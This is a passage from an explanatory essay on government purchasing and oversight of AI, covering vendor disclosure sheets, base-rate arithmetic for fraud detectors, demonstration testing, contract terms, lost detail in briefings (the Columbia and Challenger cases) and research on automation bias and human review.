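Kuehnert and colleagues nevertheless defend the FactSheet, arguing that it works poorly as an assessment but can start a conversation in which vendors disclose more. One vendor wrote that poor performance would "totally depend on the use case", and an agency could reply by describing its own use and asking for results on that. Another said it managed bias through mandatory human review, so the buyer could ask who the reviewers are and what they check. A privacy specialist recalled a vendor that answered imperfectly but in good faith because it knew the questions weren't a "gotcha".

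This is plausible, but the evidence for it is participants' own accounts. Kuehnert and colleagues did not compare purchases made with and without a FactSheet. A conversation also works only if the official can recognise an evasive answer and can delay or refuse the purchase, and Johnson and colleagues met many officials who could not do one or the other. Vendors who join the coalition have already agreed to disclose something, so those who stay out may well be less forthcoming.

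Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on their FactSheets alone, and tell local governments not to expect a FactSheet to provide a rigorous technical evaluation. Agencies that can't judge vendors' answers often rely instead on security certificates, which don't cover accuracy.

### What "95 per cent accurate" means for a fraud detector

Even a precise performance figure can mislead. Suppose the county's vendor also offers a program that flags benefit claims as possible fraud, and that 1 per cent of claims are fraudulent. The program flags 95 per cent of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves alone 95 per cent of the honest ones (its specificity).

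Out of 10,000 claims, 100 are fraudulent and the program flags 95 of them. The other 9,900 are honest, and it wrongly flags 5 per cent of those, or 495. It therefore raises 590 alerts, of which 95 are right, or about 16 per cent. In general:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × fraud rate) ÷ [sensitivity × fraud rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − fraud rate)]

If 1 per cent of claims should be flagged, and a program correctly classifies 95 per cent of those claims and 95 per cent of the rest, then about 16 per cent of the claims it flags are flagged correctly (0.0095 ÷ 0.059). The vendor can truthfully call this program 95 per cent accurate, but a program that never flagged any claim would be 99 per cent accurate.

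The share of alerts that prove correct depends heavily on how common fraud is. If the vendor had tested the program on a file in which half the claims were fraudulent, 95 per cent of its alerts would have been right. The share would be much lower in the county, where fraud is rarer. Specificity also has a large effect. If it rose to 99 per cent, about 49 per cent of the county's alerts would be right. The county should therefore ask the vendor what share of alerts proved correct in an office with a similar rate of fraud.

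A detector whose alerts are usually wrong can still be useful. A flagged claim in this example is 16 times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim picked at random, so the alerts would help an investigator decide which claims to check first. The danger is that the county treats an alert as proof of fraud and stops someone's benefits.

Michigan's unemployment agency bought a fraud detection system called MiDAS. The system wrongly accused more than 34,000 unemployed people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, according to Kim and Kesari (2026) in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists. They put its "false-positive rate" at 93 per cent, which presumably means that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong.

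Statisticians normally use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of honest people whom a system flags. The county's detector has a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, but 84 per cent of its alerts are wrong. An official who reads "false positives: 5 per cent" in a proposal could easily conclude that 95 per cent of the alerts will be right.

Kim and Kesari don't give MiDAS's sensitivity or specificity, so it may simply have been inaccurate. But the county's detector would also be wrong in about 93 per cent of its alerts if only 0.4 per cent of claims were fraudulent.

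### Twenty correct answers in a demonstration

Johnson and colleagues found that sales representatives considerably influenced what city employees believed AI could do, mainly through demonstrations that resembled sales pitches. Vendors also tended not to mention basic information about a system unless someone asked.

Suppose a representative types 20 questions into the benefits assistant, and it answers all of them correctly. If the assistant fails on a share *p* of questions, its chance of answering all 20 correctly is (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 14 per cent. The county can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than about 14 per cent, so the assistant might be flawless or might get one answer in eight wrong.

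With 300 correct answers out of 300, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of correct answers, as long as there are no failures and the number isn't very small.

The more vendors a buyer sees, the more likely it is that one will perform well by luck. Suppose three shortlisted companies all sell assistants that fail on 10 per cent of questions. Each assistant has about a 12 per cent chance of answering 20 questions without an error, and the chance that at least one does so is about 32 per cent. The scorers would probably give the contract to a company whose assistant made no errors, though its product is no better than the other two.

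These limits hold only if the test questions are a random sample of the questions residents ask. A vendor's representative will naturally choose questions the assistant handles well, and even 300 correct answers to those questions set no limit on its failure rate in use. The county could avoid this by drawing the sample from its own phone records and keeping the questions from the vendor until the test.

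Someone who knows the right answers also has to check the system's answers, because a purchasing officer won't notice an out-of-date income limit. If an experienced caseworker needs five minutes to check each answer, 300 answers take 25 hours. That is a modest amount of time for checking a system that will write to thousands of households, but much more than most people would expect to spend on a demonstration.

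A short demonstration is still worth having. Caseworkers can see whether they could use the screens and how the assistant cites the handbook, and they can ask to type a few questions themselves. One bad answer may be more useful to them than 20 good ones, because it gives them something specific to ask the vendor about.

### Signing before using

Cities often could not try a product properly before committing to it. Johnson and colleagues found that when a vendor kept its system behind a paywall, the city had to negotiate and sign a contract before its staff could access it. After the system was in use and had caused harm, several employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city struggled to reach its vendor, then discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

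Lawyers for both sides usually start from standard templates. In ongoing research, Kim and Kesari classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah:

- 77 per cent were standard boilerplate, such as clauses on events outside either party's control;
- 5.3 per cent concerned transparency, such as rights to audit the system;
- 3.0 per cent concerned cybersecurity;
- 2.4 per cent concerned fairness and accountability, such as testing for bias.

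That works out at roughly 200 provisions on transparency, slightly less than one per contract, and about 90 on fairness and accountability, fewer than one for every two contracts. Such percentages are a crude measure, because one well-written audit clause can be worth more than ten vague ones. Kim and Kesari also count indemnification as boilerplate, though it settles who pays if a resident sues. One procurement specialist in Johnson's study negotiated this with AI vendors, asking whether they would cover the city if someone sued it for bias.

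The gaps matter more because the contracts last so long, an average of seven years in a separate collection of more than 600 state AI contracts from 2023. According to Kim and Kesari, neither the MiDAS contract nor the one for its replacement had meaningful provisions for transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. They argue that such clauses could have exposed the problem before it hurt so many people. That seems right, provided someone at the agency had read the results and been willing to act on them.

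Kim and Kesari want states to require a fact sheet before they award or renew a contract. This would give officials more leverage over vendors that leave answers blank, but it would not fix the problems Kuehnert and colleagues describe. Competitors might still read what vendors write, and vendors would still know little about the models they build on.

A contract does not guarantee that the vendor will report how the system performs once it is in use. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective, but the vendor did not share evaluations or explain how to do one, so the staff had to invent their own measures. Many of the other employees interviewed thought monitoring should be the vendor's job, although a vendor has little reason to report its own bad results.

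### Purchases that skip the review

Johnson and colleagues concluded that cities acquire most of their AI without a competitive solicitation, and sometimes without any negotiation. They relied on employees' accounts rather than a count of purchases, and large cities were overrepresented among the seven they studied. But the conclusion is easy to believe because the employees described so many ways to bypass the competitive process.

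The simplest way to avoid review is to buy something cheap. Cities let employees spend up to a set amount on a government purchasing card without asking anyone. One procurement director explained that these thresholds sort purchases by risk, using price as the measure. Price is a reasonable measure for office furniture, but a chatbot subscription can cost very little and still put false information into a letter to a resident. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. An IT leader in another city said he could not see what departments bought below the threshold.

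Free tools also bypass the process. An employee in that city used a free transcription service that collected data without proper consent, which could have exposed residents' information. Donations can bypass the process on a larger scale. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025), in *Want Accountable AI in Government?*, describe how Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans software for predicting where crime would occur. Because the city paid nothing, the gift did not trigger the usual city council debate and vote. Council members did not know about the arrangement, and the public learned of it only in 2018.

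A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated. This saves work, and buying as a group may lower the price. But cities often accept the terms unchanged, so any gap in the original contract passes to every government that adopts it. In the 2023 collection of state contracts, more than four in five came through a single cooperative purchasing programme.

AI is hardest to control when it arrives in an update to software that a city already uses. Vendors add AI features under existing contracts, sometimes without telling anyone, and employees in several cities struggled to switch them off. One city stopped paying for the video-call service Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. Giving up the software that runs an office's email or case files is much harder.

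When a vendor adds AI to an existing product, evidence about the old product may not apply to the new feature. EdReports' *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026) examined the public materials of ten companies that sell to schools and found that they often cited research on established products from before the AI was added. Similarly, if a county's case-management vendor adds a fraud detector, its brochure may cite customer satisfaction from the ten years before the detector existed. The companies in the EdReports study also explained a feature's intended results more clearly than how it worked.

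Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that could cover free and cheap tools as well as formal purchases. One way to enforce such a review is to block everything that has not passed it. Sequeira reports that Chicago's public schools began blocking unapproved AI products from their network in December 2025. This block would probably miss a new feature in a product the schools had already approved.

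A review also depends on somebody noticing that a purchase involves AI. One city employee told Johnson and colleagues that, as far as the employee knew, the city had never bought anything related to AI, but coworkers said it had.

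## What briefings lose on the way to a decision-maker

The official who decides on an AI system often sees neither the vendor's answers nor the test results. Vivalt and Coville (2023) note in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* that senior policymakers often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people such as programme officers and technical advisers. Each person who shortens a finding for someone more senior has to leave something out.

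Suppose the county tests its benefits assistant on 300 past cases. The analyst reports that 279 letters (93 per cent) were correct, that the test left out students and the self-employed, and that the vendor has since replaced the model. The department head shortens this to "performed well in testing, with some limitations", and in the papers for the county's board it becomes the heading "Tested: no major concerns". Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before. But the board will probably rely on that heading when it decides, and the heading doesn't show that seven letters in 100 were wrong, that nobody checked letters to students or the self-employed, or that the county no longer has the model it tested.

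The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is an unusually well-documented case of this, because investigators published the slides, a meeting transcript and the engineers' emails.

### The Columbia slide

In January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. While it was in orbit, engineers at Boeing, a NASA contractor, had estimated the damage using a program called Crater. Parker, Chao and colleagues (2003), in *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, set out the results in 13 slides.

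Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, later analysed the sixth slide, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) included his analysis in its report. These are the slide's main points, in order:

| What the engineers wrote | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Title: "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | In past tests, Crater had predicted more damage to the heat-resistant tiles than the foam caused |
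| Crater "overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" | This is the evidence for the title |
| Soft foam needs "significant energy" to break the hard coating, for example 200 feet per second for a piece of 3 cubic inches | A small piece gets through only if it is moving fast |
| "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | "It" is damage to the tiles |
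| Once foam is through the coating, it can cause "significant damage", and so can minor variations in energy | If the estimate is slightly off, the damage could be much worse |
| "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" | Nobody had tested anything like this strike |
| The foam block's volume was 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the test | The block was 640 times the size of the test piece |

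Later analysis reduced the ratio from 640 to 400. Even if Crater overestimated the damage from pieces hundreds of times smaller, that is still little reason to expect it to overestimate the damage from this one. The last line therefore undermines the title. Tufte suggested replacing the title with "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". He also counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly", whose meanings ranged from a detectable difference in a test to damage that would kill everyone on board.

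The title mattered because the engineers were using Crater's supposed caution to discount an alarming result. Crater had predicted a gouge 4.7 inches deep at one point on the wing, where the tile was less than 3 inches thick. The engineers assumed that the tile's tougher bottom layer, which Crater did not account for, would stop the foam. On the seventh slide, they estimated that a block this large would break the tile coating at 33 feet per second. They put the block's speed at 720 feet per second and its angle to the surface at 10 degrees, so its speed perpendicular to the tile was 720 × sin 10°, or about 125 feet per second, nearly four times the threshold.

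Parker and colleagues dropped another condition within the same slides. The front edge of the wing was made of carbon panels instead of tiles, and on the second slide they wrote that they had no test data on foam hitting these panels. By the eighth slide, they called the panels "clearly capable" of withstanding impacts of at least 15 degrees, based on data for ice, which is harder than foam. In their summary, they wrote that damage to the panels would be limited to the coating, and did not mention the missing tests. In July 2003, investigators fired a 0.76-kilogram piece of foam at one of these panels. According to Warwick, it punched a hole 16 inches across, and a member of the Board said the test had established the "direct cause" of the accident.

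### From 40 minutes to one line

The engineers presented their slides at 7 a.m. on 24 January. They had cut the briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes, and they stressed how much was uncertain. An hour later Don McCormack, who managed the engineering support room, summarised it for the mission's managers in about three minutes, without the slides.

The transcript published by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board shows that McCormack told the meeting the engineers had one more case to run and that there was "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, where it hit and at what angle. He also said there was no sign that heat would burn through the wing. Linda Ham, who chaired the meeting, restated this as "no safety of flight, no issue for this mission". Nobody asked a technical question, such as how large the uncertainty was or whether it could change the conclusion.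 Within the hour, someone had logged the "bottom line" that there appeared to be no safety issue, though tiles might need repair. The official minutes did not mention the foam strike.

The engineers had also wanted photographs of the wing, which could have shown where the foam hit and how much damage it did. They considered adding a slide about this but dropped the idea. Managers had already turned down requests for images, and at the 24 January meeting they heard a conclusion but no proposal to get photographs, the only step that might have tested it.

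Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the engineers' team, noticed part of the problem. Two days later he emailed colleagues that they had left Ham with the impression that all the work was finished. McCormack corrected this at the next meeting, but it made no difference, because the engineers had by then run the last case, using Crater again, and again found no danger to the flight.

Blaming the accident on a slide would be a mistake. The engineers concluded that the shuttle could land safely, so even a perfect summary of their work would have been wrong. The managers had also largely made up their minds. A tile expert they trusted had told them that the damage was a maintenance matter, and before McCormack spoke, a colleague reported telling the crew there were "no concerns". A clearer slide would have given a doubtful manager something to ask about, but perhaps none had doubts. It is also easy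 to read a slide with hindsight. *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002) criticises Tufte's analysis of an earlier shuttle accident for failing to establish what the engineers knew or believed at the time.

The Board thought managers should have received, and demanded, a numerical range of uncertainty. It also objected to NASA's habit of using slides in place of technical reports. Tufte, in *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, notes that a second review group reached the same view in 2005. He also criticises the red, yellow and green ratings that governments like to use, because a colour hides both the number behind it and where the cutoffs were set. If the county rated its assistant green, its board would not know whether green started at 90 per cent correct or at 99.

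### The Challenger estimates

The earlier accident was the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated it. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that people at NASA put the chance of a flight ending in disaster at anywhere from roughly 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

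The shuttle's record was much closer to the engineers' estimate. By Tufte's count, NASA lost two shuttles in 113 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been less than one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 31 per cent.

Engineers did not all agree, however. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail:

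| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer consulting for NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's engineers were about 30 times as optimistic as NASA's own, so technical training did not guarantee a realistic estimate. Feynman did not trace how the engineers' figures changed on their way to managers, so we can't conclude that summarising caused the gap between the two groups' estimates. The managers seem to have reasoned differently from the start. In one document, NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

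Feynman found a technical term that had lost its meaning. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets to a third of their radius. In an experiment, a seal had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three". But the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all. He pointed out that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because the design has already failed and nobody knows how far the next crack will go.

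People can also make a problem look smaller by reclassifying it. NASA had found cracks in the engines' turbine blades, and some there argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. Feynman observed that this made the cracks a maintenance problem instead of a safety problem. He accepted that this might be right, but asked how anyone knew that a crack would always grow slowly enough. Seventeen years later, Columbia's managers also treated the foam strike as a maintenance issue. A vendor could similarly log an invented eligibility rule as a "content quality" issue, which would keep it out of the error rate.

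### How officials respond to evidence

Investigators study the briefings that came before disasters, so their reports can't show how often a short briefing misleads anyone. Researchers can run experiments that vary the evidence and measure how officials respond.

Vivalt and Coville ran an experiment about aid programmes, not AI, with 400 people, most of them at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment and assigned probabilities to the possible effects. They then saw hypothetical results from two studies and made a new estimate. The results were randomly better or worse than they had expected and came with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals (ranges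 showing how uncertain a result is).

The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the new evidence:

*k* = (new estimate − old estimate) ÷ (study result − old estimate)

Someone who expected a rise of 2 percentage points, saw a result of 4 and moved to 3 has a *k* of 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, *k* should depend only on how uncertain the two figures are:

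*k* = variance of old estimate ÷ (variance of old estimate + variance of study result)

If the two are equally uncertain, *k* should be 0.5. If the study's margin of error is three times as wide, its variance is nine times as large and *k* should be 0.1. *k* should not depend on whether the news is good or bad.

In the experiment, good news roughly doubled the odds that a participant would move more than halfway to the new result. The average rise in *k* was 0.17 on one version of the test, but it was smaller and not statistically significant when the researchers counted only values between 0 and 1.

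The evidence that people neglect uncertainty is weaker. Participants paid too little attention to the width of the confidence interval, but the main test was significant in only one of three versions. In a separate task, participants divided aid money between programmes, knowing that the researchers would carry out one participant's choices. Wide intervals lowered the share they gave to cash transfers by 8.4 percentage points, so people did not ignore the intervals, but they did not respond any less to a high estimate when its interval was wide.

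Policymakers began with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville found no significant difference between the groups in how they handled new evidence, though with so few policymakers they could have missed one. An adviser who summarises test results may therefore be as prone to these biases as the official who reads the summary. In a simulation based on the results, the biases distorted people's confidence more than their estimates. A typical participant who saw six studies ended up expecting an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1, and the range they considered likely was 2.2 points wide when it should have been 3.2.

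Good news may also reach more people than bad news. During Columbia's flight, NASA engineer Robert Daugherty simulated landings with two flat tyres. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, he shared the worst scenario only with his managers and a few engineers, while the favourable results went to a wider group. If officials receive mostly good news and also give it extra weight, both errors lead them to underestimate the risk.

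The other experiment was about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to send each of about 7,300 US state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others contained neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the control group, about as much as the factual emails did. Stressing economic competition rather than ethical harm made no difference.

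"Engagement" meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, clicking to register for a webinar, or attending it. The 30 per cent is a relative increase, so it could represent a small number of offices, and an aide may have done the clicking. In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff call the stories "at least as persuasive" as expert information. The abstract of their journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, refers to "gaining the attention of policymakers", which is closer to what they measured. A legislator who clicks on the story of Williams's arrest may not change their mind about facial recognition. The story is still useful because it shows one way the technology can fail, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

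Legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more with the emails. The legislators who most needed the information were therefore harder to reach.

### Who briefs governments on AI

Legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 AI bills in the first part of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Congress is also working on AI, often without enough technical staff. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described aides who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI".

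AI companies fill much of this gap with their own briefings. They know more than anyone about their models, including the unreleased ones, but they also sell the models and would have to obey any new law. A company's briefing can be entirely true and still omit the test result that would hurt sales. Hammond's example is Nvidia, which employs many experts on chips and earns its money from chip sales that Congress may restrict. Private briefings also usually leave no public text for other experts to check.

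Lobbyists are paid to change or stop a bill. They can usefully explain how a rule would affect their client, but they have little reason to volunteer how other people would be affected without it. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying and Google spent $16.5 million, though not all of it on AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million.

Fellowships place technical people in government, usually for a limited time. Wagstaff (2026), a machine-learning researcher who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for almost two decades, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI as a fellow in 2023 and 2024. Someone with that background can read the technical report and tell the senator what the summary left out. But critics say such fellowships too often have links to the technology industry, and a fellow who hopes to work for an AI company next has a reason not to annoy it. The Foundation for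 American Innovation, which trains congressional staff on AI, also co-sponsors a network that takes senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

Congress used to have its own source of technical advice. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office wrote about 750 reports in 23 years. Committee heads requested the reports, and a board of 12 legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The office closed in the 1990s as part of Newt Gingrich's push for smaller government. It cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

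Its closure took away a shared body of experts who had nothing to sell, and reports that both parties could use as a basis for debate. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, told Transformer that legislators need a broker to help them understand "what they're not being told". Nobody did this at the Columbia managers' meeting, where safety staff were present but asked nothing. But a parliamentary office also has a conflict of interest, because the politicians it advises choose its topics, and its staff know that an unwelcome report could lead to funding cuts.

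The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, set up a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kosar considers it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for the closed office. Germany kept its own equivalent, which produced a study of generative AI for parliament six months after ChatGPT's release.

Government testing institutes can run the model themselves, which most advisers can't do. Britain's AI Security Institute may exceed normal civil service pay limits to attract people who could work for AI companies, and those people may later go back to the companies. An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the developer. It also answers to a government that may be hoping for investment from the same firms.

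Officials who brief their superiors can also have a stake in the decision. Emil Michael, for example, was still negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic when he wrote the memo that Pete Hegseth relied on to exclude the company.

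## Trust in automation and the promise of human review

Officials who can't inspect a system and see only a short briefing on it have to decide how far to trust it. They often hear that a person will check its output before it affects anyone. Researchers have tested how well people judge a machine's advice, but mostly with people who use a system rather than people who approve one.

### What trust rests on

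Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on trust from psychology, sociology, neurology and the study of organisations. They argue that trust guides how far people rely on a system when it is too complex to understand fully. People base this trust on information about the system's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it, for example the share of the county's benefits letters that are correct. Process is how it works and whether that suits the task, for example whether it searches the handbook before writing. Purpose is what the designers built it for and whether anyone is now using it for something else.

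Vendors' FactSheets contained much more about purpose than about performance. An official who relies on them will probably trust a product because it was designed for benefits offices, but that is a poor guide to how many letters it will get wrong.

Lee and See judge the quality of trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity:

- **Calibration** is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. If an official expects 99 per cent of letters to be correct and the true figure is 93, the official's trust is too high.
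- **Resolution** is how closely trust follows differences in capability. An official who would trust an assistant that gets 80 per cent of letters right about as much as one that gets 98 per cent right has poor resolution.
- **Specificity** is whether trust attaches to particular functions and particular times. An official might trust the assistant on wages but not on the rules for students, and withdraw that trust when the vendor replaces the model.

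Too much trust can lead people to rely on automation when they shouldn't, which Lee and See call misuse, and too little can lead to disuse, where people reject automation that would have helped.

People can adjust their trust in a system as they use it. A driver who feels an automated car drift towards the kerb will trust it less on the next bend. In *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, Kraus et al. (2019) describe calibrated trust as the result of a process involving the user, the system and the situation.

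The official who approved the county's assistant gets almost none of this feedback. The few signs the official does get, such as usage figures and complaints, are hard to interpret. A month without complaints could mean that the letters were right, or that residents didn't know they were wrong. The official's trust is therefore likely to stay about the same as it was after the demonstration.

Caseworkers who check the letters get more feedback, but mainly about the errors they catch. A wrong letter that they approve looks like a correct one until somebody appeals, so they may overestimate how reliable the assistant is and how well they check its work. An official who asks them how the system is doing will get an honest answer, but probably one that is too favourable.

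### Experiments with right and wrong advice

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing what it fails to flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice because it comes from a machine. Experimenters usually study both by having people answer a question, then showing them advice and seeing whether they change their answer.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. In most rounds they then saw advice, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

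Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their AI background, a mixture of knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with intermediate scores and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot see its limits. This only partly fits Tully's finding that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it.

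The curve is weaker evidence about good judgement than it looks, because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Someone who ignored correct advice would score the same as someone who spotted a mistake. There were also few people near the top of the scale, and only 25 participants answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

Participants who were better at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right changed them 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. In the county, this would be a reason to give the letters to experienced caseworkers rather than temporary staff.

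In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for members of the public.

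Those percentages include the trials in which the AI's advice was right, so automation bias could not occur. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the public's followed it. An official who wants to know how often a reviewer will miss an error needs these higher figures.

Kahn and colleagues also report that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, at 44.4 per cent of the cadets' trials and 45.1 per cent of the public's. But they counted a trial as aversion whenever the AI was right and the participant did not switch answers, which seems to include participants who were already right. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it can't have left out many trials in which the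 cadet and the AI agreed. Much of the reported aversion may therefore be agreement, and the figures don't show which error was more common.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' advantage could come from their military training, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the public, and they took part three years after the public did. They still followed wrong advice less often after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background. AI background made no significant difference in this analysis, which doesn't fit well with the theory that it drives automation bias.

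Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still in testing. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so it was unrelated to the description, though Kahn and colleagues see the result as a sign of well-founded confidence. It is sensible to prefer a tested system in real life, but the result should worry anyone who reads vendors' proposals, because a vendor can write "extensively tested" without including any test results.

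Reviewing letters is more like the task in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), which asked 2,784 Americans to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Those who had to make corrections let more errors through, presumably because accepting a figure was less work.

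Their overall accuracy was still slightly higher, at 68 per cent against 66. Since they missed more errors, they must have wrongly changed fewer correct figures. A county that makes its caseworkers rewrite every faulty letter could likewise send out more bad letters but spoil fewer good ones.

Beck and colleagues had surveyed participants' attitudes to AI a week earlier, and these attitudes predicted performance better than age or other demographics. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall. A bonus for good work made no consistent difference. These results suggest an office shouldn't choose its most enthusiastic AI users as its reviewers, though the participants were online workers with no stake in the figures.

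Other experiments have found no automation bias. In a Dutch series on public-sector decisions, participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. But in the second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with Dutch civil servants, who may have been more careful after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits.

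In *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Officers like these could correct a faulty system where their own judgement is sound, but their review would not correct a bias they share with it.

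### Why the results differ

Studies disagree about automation bias partly because their participants differed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. In all four, the participants were experts doing tasks that matched their work. Many of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no reason to care about the answer. In the studies where experts did realistic tasks and still showed automation bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

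The tasks also differ in how easily people can check the advice. A participant with a clear picture of an aircraft and a guide to wing shapes can see when the AI is wrong, but someone predicting how a teacher will perform next year has nothing to check against. Most of the studies that found automation bias involved predictions. A benefits letter falls in between, because the right answer is in the handbook but takes time to find.

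The experiments measure different things. The Dutch researchers compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person, so people who trusted both too much would show no automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn counted how often people changed their answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, calculated the share of all AI-assisted estimates in which the doctor was right at first, the AI was wrong and the doctor's final estimate was also wrong.

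The pathology study measures automation bias as a share of all cases, which can make a serious problem look small. Suppose the county's assistant gets 5 per cent of letters wrong and its reviewers approve every letter. Their measured automation bias could not exceed 5 per cent, even though they catch no errors.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. That is a fair reading of the evidence, so an official can't use any of these experiments to predict what share of errors a reviewer is likely to catch. It is encouraging that the county's reviewers would be caseworkers doing their own job, but they would be checking large numbers of fluent letters, and correcting a letter would take more effort than approving it.

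### Green's case against relying on review

Human review is a popular answer to doubts about an AI system. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world that call for it. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, others require that a person be able to overrule it, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement.

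Green first objects that most research suggests people can't do what these policies expect. Having someone click "approve" easily satisfies a ban on solely automated decisions. Reviewers with real discretion often use it badly. In several American jurisdictions, judges who saw risk scores for defendants frequently overrode recommendations to release them, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. London police officers thought matches from a live facial recognition system were correct about three times as often as they actually were.

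The stricter policies call for reviewers to understand the algorithm, but Green argues that this helps less than one might expect. In some experiments, explanations made people trust an algorithm's recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Agencies also often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

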